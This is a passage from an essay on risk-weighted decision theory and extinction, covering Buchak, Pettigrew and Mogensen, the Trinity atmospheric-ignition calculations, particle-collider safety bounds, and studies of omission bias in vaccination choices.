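### Disputing the theory of risk

A defender of expected utility can reject Buchak's theory altogether and explain the Allais preferences another way, for example by counting regret at missing a certain million as part of the outcome. Another response accepts risk aversion in private life but not in charity. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, argues that risk aversion can be a good reason to divide a donation among several organisations. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues against this line of thought that people choosing between gambles with other people's welfare should maximise expected welfare.

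Buchak's theory can also make it seem wise to give up a useful option. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets whose civilisations have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias, worth −100 each. With r(p) = p², the gamble on each planet scores −2, slightly worse than extinction at 0. Humanity, on one of the planets, can end itself now and leave the other alone, which scores −2. Or it can wait for technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilisation there too, before ending itself. Waiting scores −15.5, even though it only adds a chance to avoid a gamble that the theory ranks below extinction. The score falls because the added possibility of extinction on both planets reduces the weight given to utopia more than the weight given to dystopia.

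Even some people who accept Buchak's theory object to the second conclusion. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see little reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk, except as their legal proxy or elected representative, and think that the climbers' lack of consent explains the case better. They also describe a parent whose child will have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. The child will grow up cautious if the family lives in a suburb and will enjoy risk if it lives in the city, but each possible life will be slightly worse in the city. If each option is judged by the attitude to risk that the child would have there, the city can rank higher, even though it offers the same chances of slightly worse lives.

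Mogensen argues that respect for other people's attitudes does not support Pettigrew's method. *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew's reply to an earlier draft, illustrates the problem. Two cautious people, Asa and Bea, can each have 2 units for certain, or one of them can have 5 and the other nothing, depending on the stock market. Both prefer the certain 2, but the gamble always gives a higher total, 5 against 4, so a donor who cares about the total will choose it whatever attitude to risk they adopt. Pettigrew replies that the donor has to justify the choice of risk attitude to Asa and Bea, not the decision itself. Mogensen finds it implausible that respect for people would require the donor to consult their attitudes but allow the donor to override what they both want. He would start from each person's own prospects, but these are undefined for someone who exists in only some of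 the possible futures. The four futures in Pettigrew's model contain largely different people, so this objection seriously weakens the second conclusion.

Pettigrew is undecided about what follows. He expects many readers to treat the result as a refutation of total hedonism or of consequentialism, but an absurd conclusion does not show which premise is false. Giving up Buchak's theory also has drawbacks, because a donor who returns to unbounded expected value must fund survival mainly for the sake of a 1 in 100,000 chance of a wonderful future, and must accept Cowen's flip if two Earths are twice as good as one.

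Whether risk aversion favours survival or extinction depends on which possible outcome is worst. In Cowen's game the worst outcome is extinction, and a person with r(p) = p^1.5 refuses the flip because it is worth 0.73 to them, while refusing is worth 1. In Pettigrew's model the worst outcome is a billion years of misery, and the same person would give money to hasten extinction. If no possible future were worse than extinction, they would fund survival. As Mogensen puts it, the survival of humanity is "a kind of gamble", and a cautious person still has to judge how likely it is to go badly and how bad it could be.

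## The first atomic test and the particle colliders

Cowen and Pettigrew could stipulate the odds in their examples, but physicists have twice had to work out such odds before running an experiment. Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb feared that it would set fire to the atmosphere, and half a century later critics warned that new particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Physicists now think neither disaster was possible, but at the time the people in charge could rely only on calculations, and they had to decide how small a risk was acceptable. Refusing to go ahead would have meant giving up far more in the first case than in the second.

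### The fear of a burning atmosphere

The first atomic bombs released energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Fusion, which powers the Sun, releases energy by joining light nuclei, and it starts only at very high temperatures. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, was discussing the theory of a fission bomb with a few physicists at Berkeley. One of them, Edward Teller, already hoped to use such a bomb to ignite a much larger fusion bomb, and he asked what the same heat would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen. If two nitrogen nuclei fused, the energy they released might heat the air enough for more nitrogen to fuse, and the reaction could spread around the world. The hydrogen in seawater raised the same worry.

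Hans Bethe, another member of the group, described what happened next in a 1991 interview with the journalist John Horgan, printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to see Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He placed these events in 1942, but Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates Oppenheimer's visit to July 1943. Teller later had the physicist Emil Konopinski study the problem in detail at Los Alamos.

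The best-known account of the calculation is the Los Alamos report LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) dates it to August 1946, and the government declassified it in 1973. Nobody could therefore have relied on it when approving the Trinity test of July 1945. However, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), which compares AI releases with Trinity, describes the report as finished before the test. The wartime reasoning was probably similar to the report's.

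Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen would add energy to a region of hot air with the rate at which the region would lose energy. Nobody had measured the reaction, so they made pessimistic assumptions, including that nuclei would fuse whenever they collided. The region would lose energy because hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate when nuclei deflect them. Because air is transparent, most of that radiation escapes without heating the air nearby. The reaction could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss, and they found that the loss was greater at every temperature.

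The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan (2023) added to *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, notes that at the most dangerous temperature the energy lost was only about 1.6 times the energy gained. But that temperature is tens of billions of degrees, compared with tens of millions at the centre of the Sun, and no weapon then under consideration could have heated enough air to it. In a large enough fireball, light would also carry off extra energy after colliding with hot electrons, an effect that Compton himself had discovered.

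A ratio of 1.6 is more reassuring when every doubtful assumption exaggerates the danger. The three physicists still acknowledged a "distant probability" that a more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself. They recommended further work because their argument was complex and had too little experimental support.

Gregory Breit's group repeated the analysis in the early 1950s, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and reached essentially the same conclusion. In 1975 the Livermore weapons laboratory simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air, again with exaggerated reaction rates. The nitrogen stopped burning after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy, and the laboratory's director, Batzel, called a self-sustaining reaction "completely impossible". In a similar simulation of the sea, with more than a hundred times the real concentration of heavy hydrogen, fusion added 0.006%.

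### Compton's three in a million

The most famous number in this story comes from an article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Compton and published in March 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003), Compton reportedly said he had decided to stop the test if the chance of global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, which is a ninth of that and appears to be a slip.

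Compton may never have applied such a limit. LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe and no basis for deriving one. When the physicist H. C. Dudley repeated Buck's story in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. In 2000 Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and thought it far too large. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

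Kent nevertheless thinks that Compton probably said it. As far as he knows, Compton never corrected the article, though it portrayed him as having gambled with humanity's future. Bethe's later certainty doesn't settle the matter, because soon after the war he told a Senate committee only that igniting the air or the sea "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported. Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the subject and played down how much concern there had been in 1945. The figure is therefore poor evidence about the physical danger, but it may well show what risk Compton considered tolerable.

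About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, before counting later generations. Kent's crude estimate of those generations assumes that 10 billion people live at any one time, each for a hundred years, for the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable. That makes 10^17 future lives, and the same risk would mean an expected loss of 300 billion of them.

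### What refusing was thought to risk

Compton and Oppenheimer feared that German scientists would build an atomic bomb first. According to Nautilus, they decided to carry on with their own bomb while trying to find out whether it could ignite the air or the sea. Hillaby (1956) wrote in a review that Leo Szilard, another physicist on the project, was prepared to drop an atomic bomb on Germany because he was sure that a Nazi victory would destroy even more lives.

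Buck also quoted Compton as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Taken literally, this rules out any risk, so it is hard to reconcile with a limit of three in a million. The limit would be a break-even risk only under particular assumptions. Suppose that refusing would have raised the chance of a Nazi victory by ten percentage points. A three-in-a-million risk of extinction balances that increase if a Nazi victory would have destroyed 0.003% of everything at stake. Counting only the people then alive, that equals about 70,000 deaths, far fewer than Szilard expected. Anyone who shared his fears and counted this way should have tolerated a much higher risk of extinction.

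Counting future generations can lead to the opposite result. If Nazi rule had ruined a thousand years out of a possible billion, it would have destroyed only a millionth of the future, and the break-even risk would have been one in 10 million. This calculation would not apply to a tyranny that never ended, which could itself have been an existential catastrophe.

Refusing to go ahead might not have removed the danger of ignition either. Nitrogen would have behaved the same way in a German test, so if the Allies had stopped and Germany had continued, people would have faced the same risk a little later. Refusing would have prevented that risk only if nobody else was about to build a bomb.

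Germany had mostly given up on an atomic bomb by 1942, largely for logistical reasons, according to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. German physicists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war. Hitler had heard that a chain reaction might not stop, and joked that the scientists might one day set the globe on fire, but Nautilus says this was not why the project lapsed. American investigators found evidence in Strasbourg in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, and Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Trinity test.

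By July, the original reason for accepting the risk had gone. Refusing the risk would no longer have given Hitler an advantage, and would have put off any danger of ignition for as long as no other country built a bomb. The remaining reason was the war with Japan. Compton believed that the Emperor was willing to surrender but that fanatics would have fought on desperately. If the bomb shortened the war, it could still have saved more than 7,000 lives. But any such calculation must also include the people the bombs killed, at least 150,000 in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

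Postponing the test would also have done less harm after Germany's defeat than before it. A delay in the summer of 1945 would have prolonged the fighting in Asia, if the bomb was going to end it, but it could not have let Germany build a bomb first. By then the physicists had been able to study ignition for about three years without delaying the project, because only exploding a bomb could ignite the air.

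The fear never quite disappeared. At the test site, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, was so startled by the length of the flash that he briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited. But Bethe said his only worry that morning was that the bomb would fail to explode.

### Strange matter, black holes and cosmic rays

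In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Newspapers and readers' letters raised the possibility that the collider would destroy the planet. Similar fears arose in 2008 about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, which collides protons at higher energies. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes three ways critics thought a collider might destroy the planet.

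The first is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough disturbance might create a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The second involves strange matter, a hypothetical substance that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary matter. If a collider made a small, negatively charged clump of it, called a strangelet, the clump might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them until the whole Earth was strange matter. The third is a microscopic black hole that could swallow the planet from inside.

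Physicists replied that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, often with more energy than a collider can produce. If such collisions were dangerous, the Moon and many visible stars would no longer exist. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used this argument in 1983, to argue that colliders would not trigger vacuum decay.

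The comparison is less straightforward for strangelets. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, any debris flies off at great speed and might break up or pass through the Moon without reacting. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the debris can be almost at rest. In 1999, Arnon Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Galactic magnetic fields would slow the resulting strangelets, new stars would absorb them, and the stars would then explode. Because astronomers see only a limited number of exploding stars, dangerous strangelets must be rare. Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza and two colleagues instead argued from the Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years, under three sets of assumptions about how strangelets form.

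The table gives the resulting upper bounds on the risk from RHIC's planned ten years of operation, and the expected number of deaths if the true risk equalled each bound and six billion people were alive.

| Basis of the bound | Highest risk consistent with it | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
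| Jaffe and colleagues, intermediate assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

### Kent's objection

Dar and colleagues called their bound "safe and stringent". In the first version of their paper, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues gave bounds ten times weaker than those in the table, and said that a chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent argued in a 2003 paper, published in 2004, that these bounds were far too weak for the stakes. He thought that clearly no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public. A 2-in-100-million chance of killing six billion people has the same expected toll, and anyone averse to risk should consider it at least as bad.

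He also compared the bounds with existing policy. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board did not accept an annual risk above one in a million from a nuclear waste site, where an accident would typically kill fewer than ten people. The world's population is about a billion times larger than that, so a consistent policy would require an annual risk of global catastrophe well below 1 in 10^15. If the 10^17 future lives also count, the limit falls below 1 in 10^22. Kent admits that this step is controversial, and it depends on an impersonal view.

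The Moon's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it rules out only a high risk. If RHIC were almost certain to make a deadly strangelet, cosmic rays would have made thousands on the Moon, and it would almost certainly have been destroyed. But if the risk were only as high as each bound allows, cosmic rays would have made, on average, about one dangerous strangelet there in the Moon's whole history. The chance that they made none would then be e^(−1), or 37%, so the Moon could easily have survived even if RHIC were that dangerous. Kent suspects that Jaffe, Busza and colleagues overlooked this when they first called their margin comfortable. After he criticised them, they withdrew such remarks and relied on theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets do not exist.

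Those reasons matter because an upper bound shows only how large the risk could be, not how large it probably is. The evidence was consistent with a risk of zero, and Kent says the risk was exactly zero if current theory is correct. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, a 2016 legal study, also stresses that the faults in the safety papers do not imply a high probability of disaster. Kent's argument shows only that the bounds from astronomical evidence could not justify the experiment without theoretical support. But the bounds themselves depend on theory. In another paper, Kent pointed out that if strangelets usually lasted between a millionth of a second and a million years, those made at RHIC could still destroy the Earth, while almost none of those made in space would survive long enough to leave visible effects.

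Alvaro de Rujula, who led CERN's review panel, was too quick to call it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Someone who distrusts expected value for very small probabilities needs another rule for deciding when a risk to everyone is acceptable, and calling the bound safe is not such a rule.

Several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a different test, under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent objects that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. The break-even calculation supports him. The asteroid risk is the same whether or not the collider runs, so it does not change the break-even risk.

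Another reply is that Kent's limits ignore the experiment's benefits, and he partly agrees. New physics might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and even a small chance of that could outweigh a risk of 1 in 10^15. He adds that anyone making this argument would have to present the risk as worth taking, whereas the reviewers had presented it as negligible.

Trinity and the Brookhaven collider differed most in their possible benefits. Compton could weigh the danger of ignition against a Nazi victory, but Brookhaven could weigh its risk only against the value of new knowledge. No enemy was racing to build a collider, and running one would not protect anyone from an existing danger. If the knowledge was worth as much as ten lives, the break-even risk was about one in 600 million, counting only people then alive. Delay would also have done little harm. Kent thought that more theoretical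 research, and perhaps some cautious preliminary experiments, could have tightened the bounds on the risk considerably before the full programme began.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Suppose that physicists do produce a very small number. Ord and colleagues argue that nobody should accept it as the actual risk. A safety report gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument's being sound, the overall probability is

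P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term comes from the report, and the second allows for an error in it. If a report calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the second term is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Making the calculated figure smaller would barely reduce the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), CERN physicists have not published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, gave a figure of less than 1 in 10^40 at an Oxford conference. With the same allowance for error, the total would still be one in a million.

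Doubt about an argument can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Correcting for this doubt therefore matters for tiny risks but hardly affects a risk of 10%.

A reasonable guess for the chance that an argument is flawed is 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if they examined all of them as closely as the leading journals do. The strangelet argument of Dar and colleagues had about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. Errors can occur in the calculations, the model of the situation, or the underlying theory. Nuclear physicists used a faulty model for the Castle Bravo bomb, which exploded in 1954 with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. They had left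 out reactions of lithium-7, which produced most of the energy. Fallout from the explosion killed a Japanese fisherman.

The RHIC review also had a flaw. If colliders and cosmic rays could destroy planets, only people on planets that had survived would be able to consider the question. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after RHIC had run for five years. Their corrected analysis, which also used evidence about when planets form, put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The flaw didn't make the collider more dangerous, but the experts had missed it in an argument on which everyone's life might have depended.

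The remaining quantity, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate, and the error term is proportional to it. If it is one in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the error term falls from one in a million to one in a trillion. A collider could make a killer strangelet only if strange matter is stable, some of it is negatively charged, and the collider is able to produce it. Each of these is unlikely, and a mistake in the safety review would not make any of them true. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody knows what value to use, but think that anyone who relies on a very low one should justify it. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%.

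Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything we can't prove safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. Their own argument may also be mistaken. But even if there is a 90% chance that the report's figure of one in a billion is right, a 10% chance that one in a million is right raises the average to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

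The best remedy is a second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. Steven Giddings and Mangano built their 2008 analysis of black holes at the LHC this way. They showed that several theories predict that such black holes would vanish almost at once. If those theories are wrong, stable black holes made by cosmic rays should still carry an electric charge, which would trap some of them inside the Earth, yet the Earth has survived. If black holes can lose their charge without vanishing, either they would consume the Earth so slowly that it would reach the end of its natural life first, or black holes made by cosmic rays would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can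 still see.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", without giving a probability. Ord and colleagues praised the layered argument but noted that all three parts could share a mistake about the underlying physics. They wanted people from outside physics to help estimate the chance of such a mistake and decide what risk was acceptable. They also recommended that one team of experts assess the danger while another tries to prove the first team wrong. Kent had asked for acceptable limits on risk to be agreed before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and for reviewers with no stake in the result. Either proposal might have delayed a collider by months or years. Such a delay does little harm when the only loss is a later discovery, but Compton believed he was in a race with Germany and could not have assumed that waiting would do so little harm.

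## Vaccination experiments and the charge of omission bias

If the first atomic bomb had ignited the atmosphere, the physicists who built it would have caused the disaster. If they had abandoned the project in 1942 and Germany had won the war, they would only have failed to prevent that outcome. People with an omission bias would judge the physicists more harshly for igniting the atmosphere, even if the harm were no greater. Psychologists have often studied this bias with questions about vaccinating children, because they can state the exact risks of vaccinating and of not vaccinating.

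### The highest acceptable death rate

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 undergraduates about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease completely, but its side effects kill some children. The students were asked for the highest death rate from side effects at which they thought the government should make the vaccine compulsory. Any rate below 10 per 10,000 saves lives overall, so a person who only counted deaths would accept 9. Only 9% of the students accepted a rate that high. Another 57% chose a figure between 1 and 8, and 23% would not accept any deaths from the vaccine.

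Students who set a low limit often said that it was wrong to cause some children's deaths, even to save more. In another version, the vaccine could kill only children who would otherwise have died of the disease, and 47% accepted a rate of 9. Price had almost no effect, as only seven students changed their answers when the vaccine cost $10 per child instead of $2.

In a second experiment, 28 students decided whether to vaccinate their own one-year-old and whether to support a law requiring vaccination. The disease was a flu that again killed 10 in 10,000. In some versions, the students were told that 100 in every 10,000 children were particularly vulnerable, but that no test was available to identify them. The table shows the highest death rate the students would accept, on average, per 10,000 vaccinated children.

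| Version | Own child | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine has fatal side effects | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Only an unknown group can die from the flu | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Only an unknown group can die from the vaccine | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Same, and a natural body chemical explains who is vulnerable | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Vaccine is harmless but sometimes fails to prevent the flu | 7.1 | 6.8 |

Someone who accepts at most 5.5 deaths from a vaccine to prevent 10 from flu is treating each vaccine death as about 1.8 times as bad as a flu death. Suppose this person applied the same weight to extinction. If refusing a step carried a 5% risk of extinction, and success would remove that risk but bring no other benefit, the highest risk they would accept from taking the step would be about 2.7% instead of 5%.

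The students also reacted differently to missing information about the two dangers. Learning that an unknown group was vulnerable to the vaccine made them more reluctant to vaccinate, but learning the same about the flu made no significant difference. A follow-up with 30 other students had the same result. Ritov and Baron suggest that people who notice they lack information want to get it before they act. This is usually sensible, but here nobody could get the information, and the overall risk was the same with or without a vulnerable group.

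The reluctance seemed far greater when 40 students could write down any number. For a vaccine that killed 10 in 100,000 children, they said on average that the flu would have to kill 2,584 before they would vaccinate, about 260 times as many. For a vaccine that killed 1,000, the average was about 11 times as many. A few very high answers can greatly raise an average, so these ratios may exaggerate the typical student's reluctance.

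### Acts and omissions with the same intention

In everyday life there are good reasons to judge harmful acts more harshly than omissions. People who fail to prevent a harm often don't know about it, while people who cause one more often mean to. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) tried to remove these differences in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*. In one story, John, a club tennis player, is about to face the champion Ivan Lendl in a final and knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper. At dinner the night before, John, who wants Lendl to be ill, either recommends a salad dressing that contains cayenne or says nothing when Lendl orders it. Of 57 students, 37 rated silence as less immoral than recommending the dressing, and one rated it as more immoral. In another story, a witness to a car accident either lies to protect the guilty driver or stays silent, and 39 of the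 57 thought silence was less bad.

The difference was smaller when the story made John's intention clearer. In this version he is about to recommend the dressing, but Lendl orders it before he can speak. Of the 33 people who said that John's intention was the same in both endings, 10 still thought the recommendation was worse, and none thought the silence was worse. In a later preregistered replication of one of the original experiments, each of 313 people read about either the harmful act or the omission, so they could not compare the two directly. Those who read about the act still rated it as more immoral than the others rated the omission.

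People can blame an act more than an omission and still choose the act when it leads to a better outcome. Spranca, Minsk and Baron also asked about a runaway train that a mechanic could switch to another track. Of 32 people, 21 thought switching the train towards three workers was worse than leaving it heading towards three others. But only two people preferred to leave three workers in danger rather than switch the train towards two.

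Their treatment experiment involved a similar choice. An infection has a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage, and a procedure prevents this but has a 15% chance of causing the same damage. The 48 participants rated both options from the viewpoints of a doctor, a patient and a public health official. They favoured doing nothing in 13% of these comparisons, even though it was more dangerous. When the experimenters swapped the two risks, participants favoured the procedure, now the more dangerous option, in only 2% of comparisons.

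### How common the bias is

These results don't fit together well. Someone who treated harm from acting as 1.8 times as bad would have refused the procedure, because 1.8 × 15% is 27%, more than 20%. If most people thought this way, far more than 13% of the comparisons should have favoured doing nothing. The vaccine questions may therefore have made people seem more reluctant to act than they would be in an ordinary choice between two options.

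Connolly and Reb (2003) made a broader criticism in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, concluding that there was no convincing evidence that a general omission bias played an important role in vaccination decisions. They asked 103 undergraduates and 192 other adults to decide about vaccination when the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced, and a clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate. In further experiments, they found problems with earlier measures that could have made it wrongly appear that most people opposed vaccination. They also argued that people's choices depended less on a general preference for inaction than on which bad outcome they expected to regret more, which gave some people a reason to vaccinate.

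Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, replied with new data that showed the bias under methods they considered appropriate. They also found a small preference for whatever is normal, but it could not explain the omission bias. They accepted that people differ a great deal and that some have the opposite bias, towards action, but they thought a bias found only in a substantial minority was still a reason for concern. This is fair if the minority can affect a public decision, but a critic can't assume that a particular person who refuses a gamble is biased just because some other people are.

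Real decisions are harder to interpret, because parents don't all believe the same figures. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (1994), Asch, Baron and colleagues sent surveys to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Parents who refused the vaccine were more likely to think it was more dangerous than going without. A parent who believed that might be mistaken, but could refuse without having an omission bias.

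### Why acting can seem worse

The most direct explanation is that people don't think of omissions as causes. In the tennis story, 26 of the students who judged silence less harshly gave clear answers about causation. Of these, 22 said that John did more to cause the illness by recommending the dressing than by staying silent, and that this justified judging the two differently. *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment norms* mentions one possible basis for this view, which is that an action can be physically connected to its result in a way that an omission cannot.

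When people judge someone for doing nothing, they also seem to consider what would have happened if that person had not been there. In another story by Spranca and colleagues, a soldier wants to miss a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. In one version he leaves an antenna pointing the wrong way, and in the other he blocks its signal by standing still beside it. He does nothing in both versions, but 14 of 27 people judged blocking the signal to be worse. Without him, the message would still have been lost in the first version but not in the second. Background risks such as asteroids would also exist without any particular decision-maker, so this way of thinking would make people feel less responsible for leaving them in place.

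Baron and Ritov later concluded that omission bias depends largely on whether someone causes harm directly, and less on whether they act. If so, people may object more strongly to a bomb test that could ignite the air than to a policy that could lead to extinction through a long series of other people's decisions, even if the risks are equal.

A second explanation is anticipated regret. *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1995) found that people tolerated less risk from a vaccine when the decision-maker would learn how the choice had turned out. But nobody would be alive to regret a gamble that ended in extinction, so a preference based on regret should be weaker for extinction than for vaccination, unless people are influenced by imagining the regret beforehand.

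*The omission strategy* argues that people's preference for causing harm by omission can be explained by the lighter blame it attracts. For example, people condemn a poisoner more strongly than someone who withholds the antidote, even when the intention and the result are the same. This motive could work differently when the risk is extinction. A leader who refused a beneficial step might face complaints for decades, but if a leader's gamble killed everyone, nobody would be left to complain. People can still condemn a gamble in advance, as critics of the Brookhaven collider did, but a decision-maker who worried only about blame afterwards would have a reason to go ahead.

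People may also refuse because they hold protected values, which they think nobody should trade for anything else. Ritov and Baron ran three experiments for *Protected values and omission bias* and found that people with such a value had a stronger bias against acts that would damage it. They connect this with an earlier proposal that protected values come from rules about what people may do, not from judgments about how good the outcomes are.

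The survival of humanity could easily be a protected value, and Compton's reported remark that Nazi slavery would be better than any risk of ending humanity seems to express one. This value can be understood in two ways. One is that humanity's survival matters above all, so people should choose whichever option has the lower total risk of extinction, even if it requires a dangerous action. The other is that nobody may do anything that could end humanity, so people should refuse the dangerous action even when refusing makes extinction more likely.

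### The objection applied to extinction

The psychologists above were writing about vaccines, medical treatment and everyday wrongs. Their findings can be combined with the comparison of transition risk and background risk to make an argument about extinction:

1. Refusing the gamble leaves humanity exposed to a risk of extinction that a successful gamble would remove.
2. That risk is at least as great as the risk from taking the gamble.
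3. The only other difference is that people would cause the extinction if they acted, while something else would cause it if they refused.
4. This difference does not justify accepting an equal or greater risk.
5. Someone who refuses the gamble therefore has an omission bias.

If the two risks are exactly equal and success brings no other benefit, both options have the same expected value and refusing isn't a mistake. The argument works only if refusing carries the greater risk or success brings some further gain. Even if refusing is a mistake, the argument can't show that omission bias caused it, because the person may have misjudged the numbers.

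Winning Cowen's game would not remove an existing danger, because refusing to play is perfectly safe. Running the particle colliders also protected nobody from asteroids or any other threat. People who objected to these gambles may have been too cautious, but the argument that a successful gamble would remove an existing danger gives no reason to call them biased against acting.

A step may also remove only part of the danger. Suppose refusing carries a 5% risk of extinction, while acting carries a 3% risk and removes half of the existing danger if it succeeds. The total risk from acting is 1 − 0.97 × 0.975, or about 5.4%, so refusing is safer. The students in the vaccine experiments did not have to consider this, because either the vaccine prevented every flu death or the stated death rate included its failures.

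### Unequal uncertainty

The students also knew both death rates, but nobody has comparable figures for extinction. Ritov and Baron modelled their questions on a real vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they said caused serious permanent brain or nerve injury in about 1 dose in 310,000. Researchers can estimate such a rate because very many children receive the vaccine, but they have no past human extinctions from which to estimate the risk of a new technology.

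As with the colliders, the possibility of a flawed safety report may be a good reason for caution. Suppose a report puts the risk of a new step at 1%, but there is a 10% chance that the report is wrong and the real risk is 30%. The overall risk is then 3.9%. If refusing carries a 3% risk, a person who allowed for the possible mistake would refuse, even though the report's own figure favours taking the step.

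The estimate of the background risk may also be wrong. If there is a 10% chance that refusing carries a 30% risk, the overall risk of refusing rises from 3% to 5.7%, and acting is safer again. The vaccine experiments suggest that people are more likely to think of correcting the risk of acting than the risk of refusing. Someone who refuses because the dangers of acting are poorly understood should therefore be able to say how well they understand the dangers of refusing.

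Once both estimates include all these doubts, uncertainty doesn't further change the expected value of a single choice. A person who dislikes uncertain probabilities might still prefer the better-known risk. That would be a reason to refuse only if the background risk is better known, and a reason to act if the background risk is more uncertain.

### Waiting, and who would live in the meantime

In the experiments, students could not delay vaccination until a test for vulnerable children became available. Ritov and Baron acknowledge that finding out whether a child was in danger before acting would normally be prudent. There may be time to research a dangerous technology before using it, in which case refusing it today does not mean choosing the background risk forever.

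Suppose a step has a 5% risk of causing extinction, and success would end a background risk of 0.1% a year. Delaying the step for ten years of research would add about one percentage point to the total risk, so the delay would improve humanity's chance of survival if the research reduced the risk of the step to below 4%.

Two risks of extinction can differ in timing as well as causation, as the same example shows. If the step goes wrong, everyone dies now, whereas if people refuse it, extinction will probably come much later, after most people now alive have died of other causes. A newborn who would otherwise live for 80 years has a 7.7% chance of dying in an extinction caused by the background risk, which is higher than the 5% risk from the step. But the step would shorten the child's life by an average of 4 years, compared with about 3.1 years for refusing, because an extinction caused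 by the background risk would usually come after the child had lived for some years. For someone with ten years left, the average loss is six months from the step and less than three weeks from refusing. On a person-affecting view, refusing is therefore better for both of them unless success would improve or lengthen their lives.

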